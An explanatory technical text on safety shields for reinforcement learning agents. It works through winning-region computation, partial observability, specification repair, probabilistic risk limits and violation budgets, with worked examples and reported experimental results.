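The rule about the valve needs an automaton with six states besides the violating one. They record whether the valve has been open for one second, two seconds or at least three, and the same for closed. Combining them with the 100 water levels gives 600 states, and two more bring the game's total to $6 \times 100 + 2 = 602$. One of these two, called "fail" here, stands for every violation of the specification. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, stands for every run that contradicts the abstraction.

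In each round, the agent opens or closes the valve, and the environment then picks any next level that the abstraction allows. (In the paper, the environment moves first by announcing an observation, but the turns alternate in the same way.) The agent loses if the game ever reaches "fail" and wins otherwise. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even though the people who use the hot water aren't trying to cause a failure, because a shield that permits no violation has to prepare for the worst possible outcome at every step.

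Let $\mathrm{Post}(x, a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $x$. A program solves the game as follows:

1. Start with $W_0$, the set of all states except "fail" and those that already violate the specification.
2. Keep a state only if some action is certain to lead to a state that is still in the set: 
$$W_{i+1} = \{x \in W_i \mid \mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for at least one action } a\}$$
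3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The procedure ends because there are finitely many states. The remaining set $W$, called the winning region, is the largest set of non-violating states in which the agent can always find an action that keeps it in the set. Outside $W$, the environment can force a violation. The shield allows action $a$ in state $x$ if and only if $\mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W$.

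For the tank, the specification counts less than 1 litre as dry, so $W_0$ contains the levels 1 to 99, combined with the six valve states. The computation then goes like this:

| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve open for one or two seconds at level 98 or 99; valve closed for one or two seconds at level 1 | The valve has to keep its setting for another second, in which the level could reach 100 or 0 |
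| 2 | Valve open for one second at level 96 or 97; valve closed for one second at level 2 | The next second could lead to a state that round 1 removed |
| 3 | None | |

So only 9 of the 594 states in $W_0$ are losing, and they determine when the valve may change. Opening a closed valve at level 94 could lead to a losing state, level 96 with the valve open for one second. Opening it at level 93 raises the level to 95 at most, which isn't a losing state, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Similarly, closing an open valve at level 3 could lead to a losing state, level 2 with the valve closed for one second, so the shield blocks closing below 4.

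The same limits follow from the three-second rule. Opening the valve can add up to $3 \times 2 = 6$ litres before the agent may close it again, and $93 + 6 = 99$ litres fits in the tank, but $94 + 6 = 100$ does not. Closing the valve can lower the level by up to 3 litres, which leaves at least 1 litre if the tank starts at level 4 but could empty it from level 3.

The shield must also force an open valve to close at level 98 or above and a closed valve to open at level 1. At medium levels, it enforces only the three-second rule.

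### What the proofs establish

The correctness proof is by induction on steps. The game starts in $W$, and every action the shield allows keeps it in $W$, whichever next state the environment picks. The game therefore never reaches "fail" as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the game starts outside $W$, no shield can guarantee this.

The shield also allows at least one action in every state in $W$, because step 2 removes any state without a safe action.

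To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues consider an action that the shield blocks. After that action, the environment can force a violation using only moves that the abstraction allows. They construct an MDP that chooses among all the allowed moves with equal probability. This MDP is consistent with the abstraction and with everything the agent has observed so far. In it, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that the designer has not ruled out. The argument is the same as the one about $M_1$ and $M_2$, with the abstraction as the prior knowledge.

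The shield interferes as little as possible only relative to its abstraction. Suppose the inflow never actually exceeds 1 litre per second. Opening the valve at level 96 would then add at most 3 litres in three seconds, which is safe. The shield still blocks it, because the abstraction allows a rise of 6 litres. A more accurate abstraction would make the shield more permissive, but someone would have to know that the abstraction was correct.

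### When the tank contradicts its abstraction

Suppose the tank springs a leak while the valve is closed, and the level falls from 8 to 5 in one second. The abstraction allows only 7 or 8 as the next level, so the game moves to the paradise state, from which the agent always wins.

If runs that violate the abstraction counted as lost for the agent, the environment could win from any state by violating it. The agent's winning region would be empty, and there would be no shield. The game is used to determine what the agent can achieve in environments that fit the abstraction, so it excludes the others.

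The guarantee therefore ends as soon as an observation contradicts the abstraction. Every action in the paradise state leads back to it, and the state belongs to $W$, so by the rule above the shield now allows every action, including closing the valve at level 2. The correctness proof remains valid because it covers only runs in which the abstraction has not yet failed. Reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm.

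However, an alarm can come too late. If the valve has been open for some time and the level is 97, the shield allows the agent to leave it open, because the level can rise only to 99 in the abstraction. If a pressure surge then pushes in 4 litres, the overflow is the first observation that contradicts the abstraction.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model, but that this is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state.

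### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Two kinds of shield can use the same winning region. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

A preemptive shield in effect removes the unsafe actions from the MDP, so the learning algorithm must handle a set of available actions that varies from state to state. A post-posed shield requires no change to the learning algorithm. It can even protect a policy that has stopped learning, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

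When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the action the agent proposed. The designer can penalize that action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without any violation taking place, or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to prefer "open" to "close" at level 3, because the valve stays open either way.

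With both options, the shield has to stay on after training. If the agent gets no penalty, its best policy may well include unsafe proposals, since the shield has always replaced them with safe actions. A penalty will probably reduce unsafe proposals, but it isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This follows the agent's ranking more closely than an arbitrary replacement would, and the agent can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

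### When learning still converges

A shield changes the effects of an agent's choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues show that this does not disrupt learning if the environment and the shield together form an MDP. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges in this one, and the best policy it can find is the best one that the shield permits.

For the process to remain an MDP from the agent's point of view, the agent generally has to observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment. If it sees only the water level, proposing "close" at level 50 will sometimes close the valve and sometimes have no effect, depending on how long the valve has been open. The result of an action then depends on the past, so the process is no longer an MDP for the agent. The agent does not need to observe the shield's state for rules about single states, such as "never enter the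 pit", if the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction.

With a post-posed shield, the method of choosing replacements also has to stay the same throughout training. It may be random, but the probabilities must not change over time.

The argument shows only that a shield preserves a convergence guarantee the learning algorithm already has. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, generally has no such guarantee, and adding a shield does not provide one.

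### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small problems, using a desktop computer. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying too long on a bomb. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for this grid and 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Violations carried a penalty, and only unshielded agents ever had a negative total reward. In the larger grid, the agent found the best route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals.

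In another test, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield again took 2 seconds to compute, and its only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shield for the water tank took less than a second to compute. Agents found an optimal policy with or without it, but took much less time with it.

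In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without a diver while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about the same as an unshielded one.

The paper plots rewards but does not count violations, so it is unclear how many the shields prevented. The experiments also did not test how shields perform with a wrong model or wrong labels. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's simulator, although the agent saw only the screen.

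### Possible transitions are enough

The algorithm uses the transition model only to find $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$, the set of possible next states. Two environments with the same transition graph therefore have the same winning region and the same shield, even if their transition probabilities differ.

A designer who does not know the probabilities can still build a shield, but that shield treats extremely unlikely accidents the same as likely ones. If every action had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a violation, the winning region would be empty. A shield with a risk limit could allow some of these actions, but building it requires information about the probabilities.

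The graph is also enough if the agent cannot see exactly which state it is in. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, study this case. An agent in such an environment would usually keep a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and update it after every observation. The update requires the transition probabilities. Carr and colleagues keep only the belief support $B$, the set of states that have a positive probability. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

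$$B' = \{s' \mid z \text{ is possible in } s', \text{ and } s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \text{ for some } s \in B\}$$

This update needs only the graph of possible transitions and observations. Discarding the weights of the states in a belief doesn't affect the guarantee, because if a policy has zero probability of reaching a bad state from that belief, it has zero probability of doing so from each state in the support, however those states are weighted.

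Suppose the grid robot is in fog and could be in either of two cells. If driving north from one of them leads into the pit, the shield blocks "north", even if the robot is almost certainly in the other cell. Sometimes the agent can solve this problem by looking first. In Evade, one of the test environments, an agent has to reach a goal without colliding with a moving robot. At one point the shield blocks moving south or east, and the agent scans its surroundings instead, which reduces the number of states it might be in.

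An environment with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible belief supports, each a set of states, so the time needed to compute a safe policy grows exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. For the small grids used as test environments, computing the shields took a few minutes at most.

### How accurate the graph has to be

Carr and colleagues prove two results about how closely the model's graph has to match the real one. If the specification only says which states to avoid, the model may contain extra transitions but must not miss any real ones. An extra transition can only make the shield stricter, but a missing one may lead to a state the agent must avoid. The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the formal definition is correct.

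If the agent also has to reach a goal with probability 1, the graph has to be exactly right. For example, if the model contains a door that does not exist, the shield may let the robot into a room with no other exit, because in the model the robot can still reach the charger from there.

Even with the right graph, a shield only keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer be sure of reaching the goal. It cannot make the agent go there. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action is certain to arrive, but there is no limit on how long this can take. In Evade, an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without a shield.

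The main experiment compared agents with and without a shield in six grid environments, over 5,000 training episodes in each. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six environments:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
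| Shield switched off gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was phased out gradually had evidently learned much of what it enforced, but only a permanent shield prevented every violation. Carr and colleagues also gave the agent the belief support without a shield. This helped it learn but did not make it safe, because the belief support describes only where the agent may be now, not where an action may lead.

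### Repairing a wrong assumption

All these guarantees fail if the model misses a real transition. RepairRL, the method presented in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, detects some errors of this kind during operation and computes a new shield. It works with GR(1) specifications, which state the assumptions about the environment explicitly, so a program can check them one by one:

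1. A monitor compares each observation with the assumptions. If one of them fails, it pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed run.
3. A synthesis program, which solves the game, checks whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The rule learner uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat this until the agent can meet what is left.

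When high water and methane occur together in the mine pump example, the repair drops the assumption that they never do. The two pumping rules then conflict, so the repair weakens one of them to "pump when the water is high and there is no methane", because the paper treats pumping in methane as the greater danger. Somebody has to set that priority, since the observations cannot determine whether an explosion is worse than a flood.

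The paper proves that the repaired assumptions allow everything the old ones allowed, plus the run that broke them, and that the agent can meet the repaired guarantees. But these guarantees may be weaker than the original ones. In the worst case, the search could end with a rule that every run satisfies, which would protect against nothing.

The monitor also cannot check every assumption. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, the specification has to assume that another methane-free period of at least two steps will always come. This is a liveness assumption, which no finite run can refute. The monitor can only warn that such a period has not occurred for a long time.

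In the pump experiment, the agents trained while the assumption held and were then tested in an environment that broke it. Success means following the repaired rules, and the figures for the learning agents are averages over ten training runs:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
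| Learning agent, RepairRL | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield in this table enforces both original rules where it can and lets the agent's action through when the rules conflict. RepairRL earned slightly less reward than this shield but followed the rules in every test. It also earned far more than the fixed controller, which follows a set pumping strategy and ignores changing energy prices.

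The second experiment used a modified version of *Seaquest*. A full tank holds 64 units of oxygen, and the shield assumes that the submarine uses one unit per step. In the test, the submarine starts using two units per step once the supply has fallen to 48. With the original shield, it ran out of oxygen in every test episode. With RepairRL, it never ran out, but the average reward was 59, compared with 225 in training.

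The repair also dropped the obligation to rescue divers at the two greatest depths, 68 and 92, because the submarine would run out of oxygen before it returned. It moves 4 units of depth per step, so the round trips take 34 and 46 steps. A full tank now lasts only 32 steps because the specification treats the faster oxygen use as permanent.

The change happened to come early enough for the submarine to surface from anywhere. Surfacing from the greatest depth takes 23 steps, and 48 units of oxygen last 24 steps at the faster rate. If the faster rate had started at 30 units, with the submarine at the bottom, the oxygen would have lasted only 15 steps, and no new shield could have brought the submarine up in time. The original shield would have allowed it to be there because 30 units would have lasted 30 steps at the original rate.

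## Shields that limit the probability of a violation

A shield that permits no violation cannot work where every action carries some risk. Even in the slippery corridor, it never lets the robot cross to cell 3, although the risk is only 0.01. If the designer accepts a risk limit of, say, 0.05, the shield can allow the crossing.

Limiting the probability of a violation requires more than the transition graph. Most of the methods below assume that the designer knows the exact transition probabilities of the part of the MDP that affects safety, but the rest can stay unknown. In the arcade game *Pac-Man*, for example, the shield needs a model of how the ghosts move but not of which dots Pac-Man has already eaten. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) estimates that, for one maze, leaving out the dots shrinks the model from about $10^{50}$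 states to $10^{12}$.

### The smallest possible risk

The minimal reachability probability $\beta(s)$ is the probability of ever entering a violating state if the agent acts as safely as possible from $s$ onwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors:

$$\beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is violating} \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

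The equation can have several solutions, and $\beta$ is the smallest. For example, if the action "stay" always keeps the robot in $s$, its term in the equation for $s$ is just $\beta(s)$, so a value of 1 could also satisfy the equation. The smallest solution gives 0, which is correct because the robot can stand still forever.

Take three states: a patch of ice, the pit, and solid floor from which the robot can no longer fall. On the ice, the robot can creep or stride:

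| Action | Falls into the pit | Stays on the ice | Reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Stride | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Here $\beta(\text{pit}) = 1$ and $\beta(\text{floor}) = 0$, which leaves one equation:

$$\beta(\text{ice}) = \min\{\,0.05 + 0.75\,\beta(\text{ice}),\; 0.10\,\}$$

If creeping gave the minimum, $\beta(\text{ice})$ would be $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$. That is more than 0.10, so striding gives the minimum and $\beta(\text{ice}) = 0.10$. Creeping is half as dangerous per step, but a robot that keeps creeping spends an average of four steps on the ice.

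For larger models, a program can use value iteration. It starts with 1 for violating states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. The value for the ice goes from 0 to 0.05, then 0.0875, then 0.10, where it stays. After $n$ rounds, the value is the smallest possible probability of a violation within $n$ steps, so a program that stops too early underestimates the risk.

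*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses variants of value iteration that also produce an upper bound. It requires a table of values in which each entry is at least as large as the value the right-hand side of the equation gives for it, because no entry in such a table can be below the true minimum. For the ice, 0.12 passes this test because the right-hand side gives 0.10, but 0.05 fails because the right-hand side gives 0.0875.

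### Comparing each action with the safest one

Write $r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$ for the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r(s,a')$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the smallest risk, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. On the ice, striding has a risk of 0.10 and creeping once before striding has a risk of $0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.125$. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, while one with δ = 0.9 blocks creeping.

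The rule compares actions with each other so that it always allows the safest one. A fixed threshold could block every action in a state where all of them are dangerous. The drawback is that if one action carries no risk, the right-hand side is zero, and any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries some risk. In cell 1 of the slippery corridor, the robot can stay where it is without risk, so a δ-shield keeps it off the bomb just as a shield without a risk limit does.

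Jansen and colleagues tested the method on *Pac-Man*. To find out how ghosts move, they watched them in small mazes and counted how often each ghost took each turn, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was relative to it. The shield then used these frequencies as transition probabilities. It looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the estimated probabilities add up over longer periods, and partly because in the long run a violation is often certain. The results cover 300 training episodes for each maze:

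| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

A game ends only when Pac-Man eats every dot or a ghost catches him. Ghosts therefore still caught the shielded agent in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in every game in the largest, though the agent collected many more dots first.

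The paper attributes the losses against three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. To save time, the program also computes the risk from each ghost separately and combines the results as if they were independent, which may have contributed to the losses. If ghosts approach from both ends of a passage, Pac-Man could escape either one alone by running the other way, so each separate risk is low even when he cannot escape both. The shield also becomes more lenient whenever the agent stops making progress.

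In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts, and the shield was active only at the crossings closest to the exit. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its episodes. The rate rose to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

The shield for the largest *Pac-Man* maze took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core. Much of that computation covers situations the agent may never encounter. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an online alternative by Könighofer and colleagues that evaluates actions during operation, looking a limited number of steps ahead, instead of computing a shield for every state and action in advance.

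A short horizon can make the wrong action look safest. Within two steps on the ice, striding leads to a fall with probability 0.10, but creeping twice does so with probability 0.0875. A shield with a two-step horizon that allows only the safest action would therefore make the robot creep. If the robot is still on the ice afterwards, the calculation gives the same result, so it creeps until it reaches the floor or falls. Its total risk of falling is 0.2, twice the minimum. A three-step horizon is long enough to show that striding is safer.

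### Small risks add up

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that even under a δ-shield, a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely. The risk $r(s,a)$ is correct only if the agent acts as safely as possible after action $a$, and the shield does not force it to.

An example from Heck and colleagues, adapted here to the grid robot, shows the problem. There are three puddles on the way to the charger, and driving through any one of them sends the robot into the pit with probability 0.1. The robot can go around the first two but has to cross the third, and the risk limit is 0.2. Crossing only the third has a risk of 0.1, crossing one of the others as well raises this to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and crossing all three raises it to 0.271. The robot may therefore cross either of the first two puddles, but not both.

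A δ-shield cannot enforce this. At each of the first two puddles, the shield compares a risk of 0.19 for driving through with 0.10 for going around. With δ = 0.5 it allows the robot through both puddles, and with δ = 0.6 it allows the robot through neither. Using a fixed threshold of 0.2 instead does not help, because 0.19 is below it both times. If there were twenty avoidable puddles instead of two, the shield with δ = 0.5 would allow the robot through all of them, for a total risk of 89%.

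Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter rule that computes an action's risk as if the agent chose the most dangerous option at every later step. This would guarantee that the risk stays within the limit but could leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose the limit for the three puddles is 0.15. Going around the first puddle has a worst-case risk of 0.19, because the robot might drive through the second. The shield would block both options at the first puddle, although going around both avoidable puddles has a risk of 0.1.

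A δ-shield can fail even when there is only one decision. With δ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.1, it allows an action with a risk of 0.14 if the safest alternative has a risk of 0.1. It also blocks an action with a risk of 0.05 if the alternative has none, even though 0.05 is within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which the shield makes each of these errors.

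### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

The puddle problem has a simple solution, which is for the shield to remember whether the robot has already crossed one. Memory does not solve the problem in general. Heck and colleagues consider two requirements:

- Safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the violation probability with the shield in place is at most the risk limit.
- Maximal permissiveness: if a policy meets the risk limit without a shield, the shield never changes any of its choices.

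The shield from the water tank example satisfies both when the limit is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that there is an environment in which no shield can satisfy both.

Suppose a robot enters a building through a door that leads to the left room or the right room, each with probability 0.5. In either room it can act carefully, which never causes a violation, or recklessly, which always does. The risk limit is 0.5.

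| In the left room | In the right room | Violation probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Now suppose that some shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

1. The policy "reckless on the left, careful on the right" meets the limit. By maximal permissiveness, the shield must let the robot act recklessly in the left room.
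2. The policy "careful on the left, reckless on the right" also meets the limit, so the shield must let the robot act recklessly in the right room.
3. Now let the robot follow the policy that is reckless in both rooms. If it enters the left room, the shield observes exactly what it observed in step 1, so it allows the reckless action. If the robot enters the right room, the shield observes what it observed in step 2 and again allows it.
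4. The violation probability is therefore 1, which contradicts safety.

The proof covers shields that record the whole run and shields that have access to the probabilities with which the agent chose each action. These shields still lack information about the room that the robot did not enter. The risk limit applies to both branches together, but the shield observes only one branch in any run.

Adding a random step before the door extends the result to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the step could take the robot to the door with probability 0.1, cause an unavoidable violation with probability 0.05, and otherwise leave the robot somewhere harmless. If the violation probability at the door is $p$, the total is $0.05 + 0.1p$, which is at most 0.1 exactly when $p$ is at most 0.5. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because the reckless action is then unacceptable in either room,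 whatever the robot would do in the other.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield has to make some assumption about the branches it does not observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues calculates as if the agent would have taken the safest action on all of them. For each choice along the observed run, it works out how much more risk the agent took than necessary, multiplies this by the probability of getting that far, and adds up the results:

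$$\sum_{k} \Pr(\text{run up to step } k)\,\big(r(s_k, a_k) - \beta(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon - \beta(s_0)$$

The right-hand side is the risk limit ε minus the unavoidable risk at the start. If a new choice would push the sum above this, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions. With the three puddles and a limit of 0.2, the robot can take an extra risk of 0.1. Crossing the first puddle uses 0.09. Crossing the second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, bringing the sum to 0.171, so the shield correctly blocks it. With the two rooms, acting recklessly in the left room uses $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, exactly the amount available. The calculation for the right room is the same, so the shield allows both, and the robot can violate the rule with certainty.

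The optimistic shield is maximally permissive, so by the theorem it can't always be safe. It guarantees only that the choices observed so far are consistent with some policy that meets the limit.

The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have taken the most dangerous action on every other branch. It starts from the highest risk any policy could have and tracks how much the agent's choices have reduced it. For the three puddles, the highest risk is 0.271, so the agent's choices must reduce it by at least 0.071. Driving through the first puddle doesn't reduce it, so the shield blocks that action. Going around reduces the highest possible risk to 0.19, after which the robot may cross the second puddle. With the two rooms, the shield never allows the reckless action, because the robot might have been reckless in the other room too. The pessimistic shield is safe, and it intervenes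 only when the observed choices are consistent with some policy that exceeds the limit.

A saturated shield is a safe shield that would become unsafe if it allowed any other policy. One example allows the reckless action only in the left room, and another only in the right. For any number $p$ between 0 and 1, a shield could also let the robot be reckless with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right, since $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. Every MDP with a policy that meets the limit has at least one saturated shield, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing one. Their proof that one exists uses the axiom of choice, except for environments in which the agent can never return to an earlier state.

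One method approximates a saturated shield by building a shield up from examples. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's runs. It adds each choice from the log if the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If a reckless choice in the left room comes first, the shield will allow it there and block it in the right room.

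The program can also start without a log and extend the shield after each episode, using the choices the agent has just proposed. It must not extend the shield during an episode. If it did so after the robot had passed through the door, it would add the reckless action for whichever room the robot had entered, and the violation probability would again be 1.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four small environments. The results below are for a drone that delivers packages in two areas of different sizes and ignores safety when choosing its actions. The risk limit is 0.2. "Allowed" is the share of the drone's choices over the first 50 steps that the shield left unchanged.

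| Shield | Small area: violation probability | Small area: allowed | Large area: violation probability | Large area: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 16.0% |
| δ-shield that limits the difference in risk, not the ratio | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 16.0% |
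| Built up during operation | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.197 | 73.3% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.200 | 74.3% |

(The figures for the optimistic and pessimistic shields and the one built up during operation come from simulations, so they are approximate.)

The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the shield that allows only the safest actions. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in both areas. The δ-shield did better than any other in the large area but had no effect in the small one, and a designer would have had to check the result before relying on it. Only the two shields built from examples were guaranteed to meet the limit while being clearly more permissive than the shield that allows only the safest actions.

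These shields need a lot of data and memory. The shield built from a log used a million recorded steps, and the shields constructed in the tests took up as much as 430 megabytes. A version that looks only at the current state takes less memory, but it can't tell whether the robot has already driven through a puddle, and it allowed just 23.9% of choices in the small area and 16.0% in the large one.

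### Splitting a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent itself decide how to distribute the permitted risk. They add a number $q$ to each state, which is the largest violation probability that the agent may still have from there on. This is its violation budget, and it starts out equal to the risk limit. When the agent chooses an action $a$, it also assigns a budget $q(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts any assignment that meets two conditions:

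$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions.

At the first of the three puddles, the robot has a budget of 0.2. If it drives through, it falls into the pit with probability 0.1. The pit has $\beta = 1$, so it needs a budget of 1, which uses up $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ of the robot's budget. The robot gets across with probability 0.9, so the remaining 0.1 allows it a budget of at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$ on the other side. At the second puddle, driving through would require 0.19, more than it has. Going around requires 0.1, because the third puddle is still to come. If the robot instead goes around the first puddle, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and can drive through the second.

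At the door, the robot has a budget of 0.5, so the average of the two rooms' budgets can be at most 0.5:

| Budget, left room | Budget, right room | Average | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Be reckless on the left only |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Be reckless on the right only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Be reckless with probability 0.5 in either room |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing, because the shield rejects this split |

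A room's budget can be higher than the original limit because the robot may not end up there.

The safety proof is by induction on the number of steps. A violating state has a budget of 1, and in any other state the probability of a violation within zero steps is 0, so the budget is at least the violation probability in both cases. If this holds for the next $n$ steps in every successor state, the violation probability over $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the successors' budgets. By the first condition, this average is at most $q$. The second condition ensures that the agent always has an acceptable choice.

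The proof does not depend on how good the policy is, so it covers an untrained agent as well as a trained one. But the limit applies to each episode separately, so an agent with a risk limit of 0.01 could still have about 100 violations over 10,000 training episodes.

If the values of $\beta$ are exact, the shield allows every policy that meets the limit. Any such policy can assign each successor state a budget equal to the policy's violation probability from that state, and the shield will accept this split. Finding the best safe policy therefore becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger set of states and actions. If the program has only an upper bound on $\beta$, the shield is slightly too strict, but less so as the bound gets tighter.

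This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two papers define shields differently. In the theorem, the shield observes the run and the agent's choice of action, but gets no information about what the agent would do elsewhere. With budgets, the agent has to commit to a risk budget for each room before the door opens. A policy that is reckless in both rooms would have to submit the split (1, 1), which the shield would reject.

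The agent therefore has to be built to assign budgets. If such a shield were put around an existing policy that only outputs actions, the designer would have to choose the split, and the theorem would apply again. For example, if the designer assigned 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the shield would interfere with a policy that is reckless only on the right, even though that policy meets the limit.

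### Several budgets for nested formulas

Under a single risk limit, all runs without a violation count as equally good, even those that came close to one. Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of entering a situation where it has a 50% chance of falling into the pit, and is otherwise safe. Its total risk is 10%, so it meets a 10% limit. A designer might still want to prevent such situations, or at least make them rare, for example because a human operator would have to take over.

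Nested PCTL formulas can express this. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, extended violation budgets to a fragment of PCTL that includes formulas such as

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathbf{G}\;\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.6}[\mathbf{G}\neg\text{unsafe}]\big]$$

The formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent only ever visits states from which it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. The robot above violates the formula because in 20% of its runs it enters a state where that chance is only 50%, so the outer probability is 0.8. It would satisfy the formula if the outer threshold were 0.5 instead of 0.9.

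The fragment also allows several requirements at once, such as one limit for collisions and another for running out of power. It excludes "eventually" and "or" between requirements, but includes a weak form of "until" that doesn't require the second condition to ever become true.

The algorithm keeps a separate lower bound on the probability of satisfying each temporal part of the formula, and the agent splits each bound among the successor states. In the example, a successor with a 50% chance of staying safe could get 0.5 for the inner part and 0 for the outer part, while the other successor gets 1 for both. If the agent reaches these successors with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted averages are 0.9 for the inner part and 0.8 for the outer part. The shield rejects this split because the outer part requires 0.9.

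A single number per state, like $\beta(s)$, no longer describes what the agent can achieve, because meeting one requirement may make another harder to meet. The program computes a set of achievable combinations for each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training, and that the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that satisfy the formula.

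If a neural network proposes a split that breaks the conditions, the algorithm mixes the proposal with a choice already known to be acceptable, in proportions that make the result acceptable.

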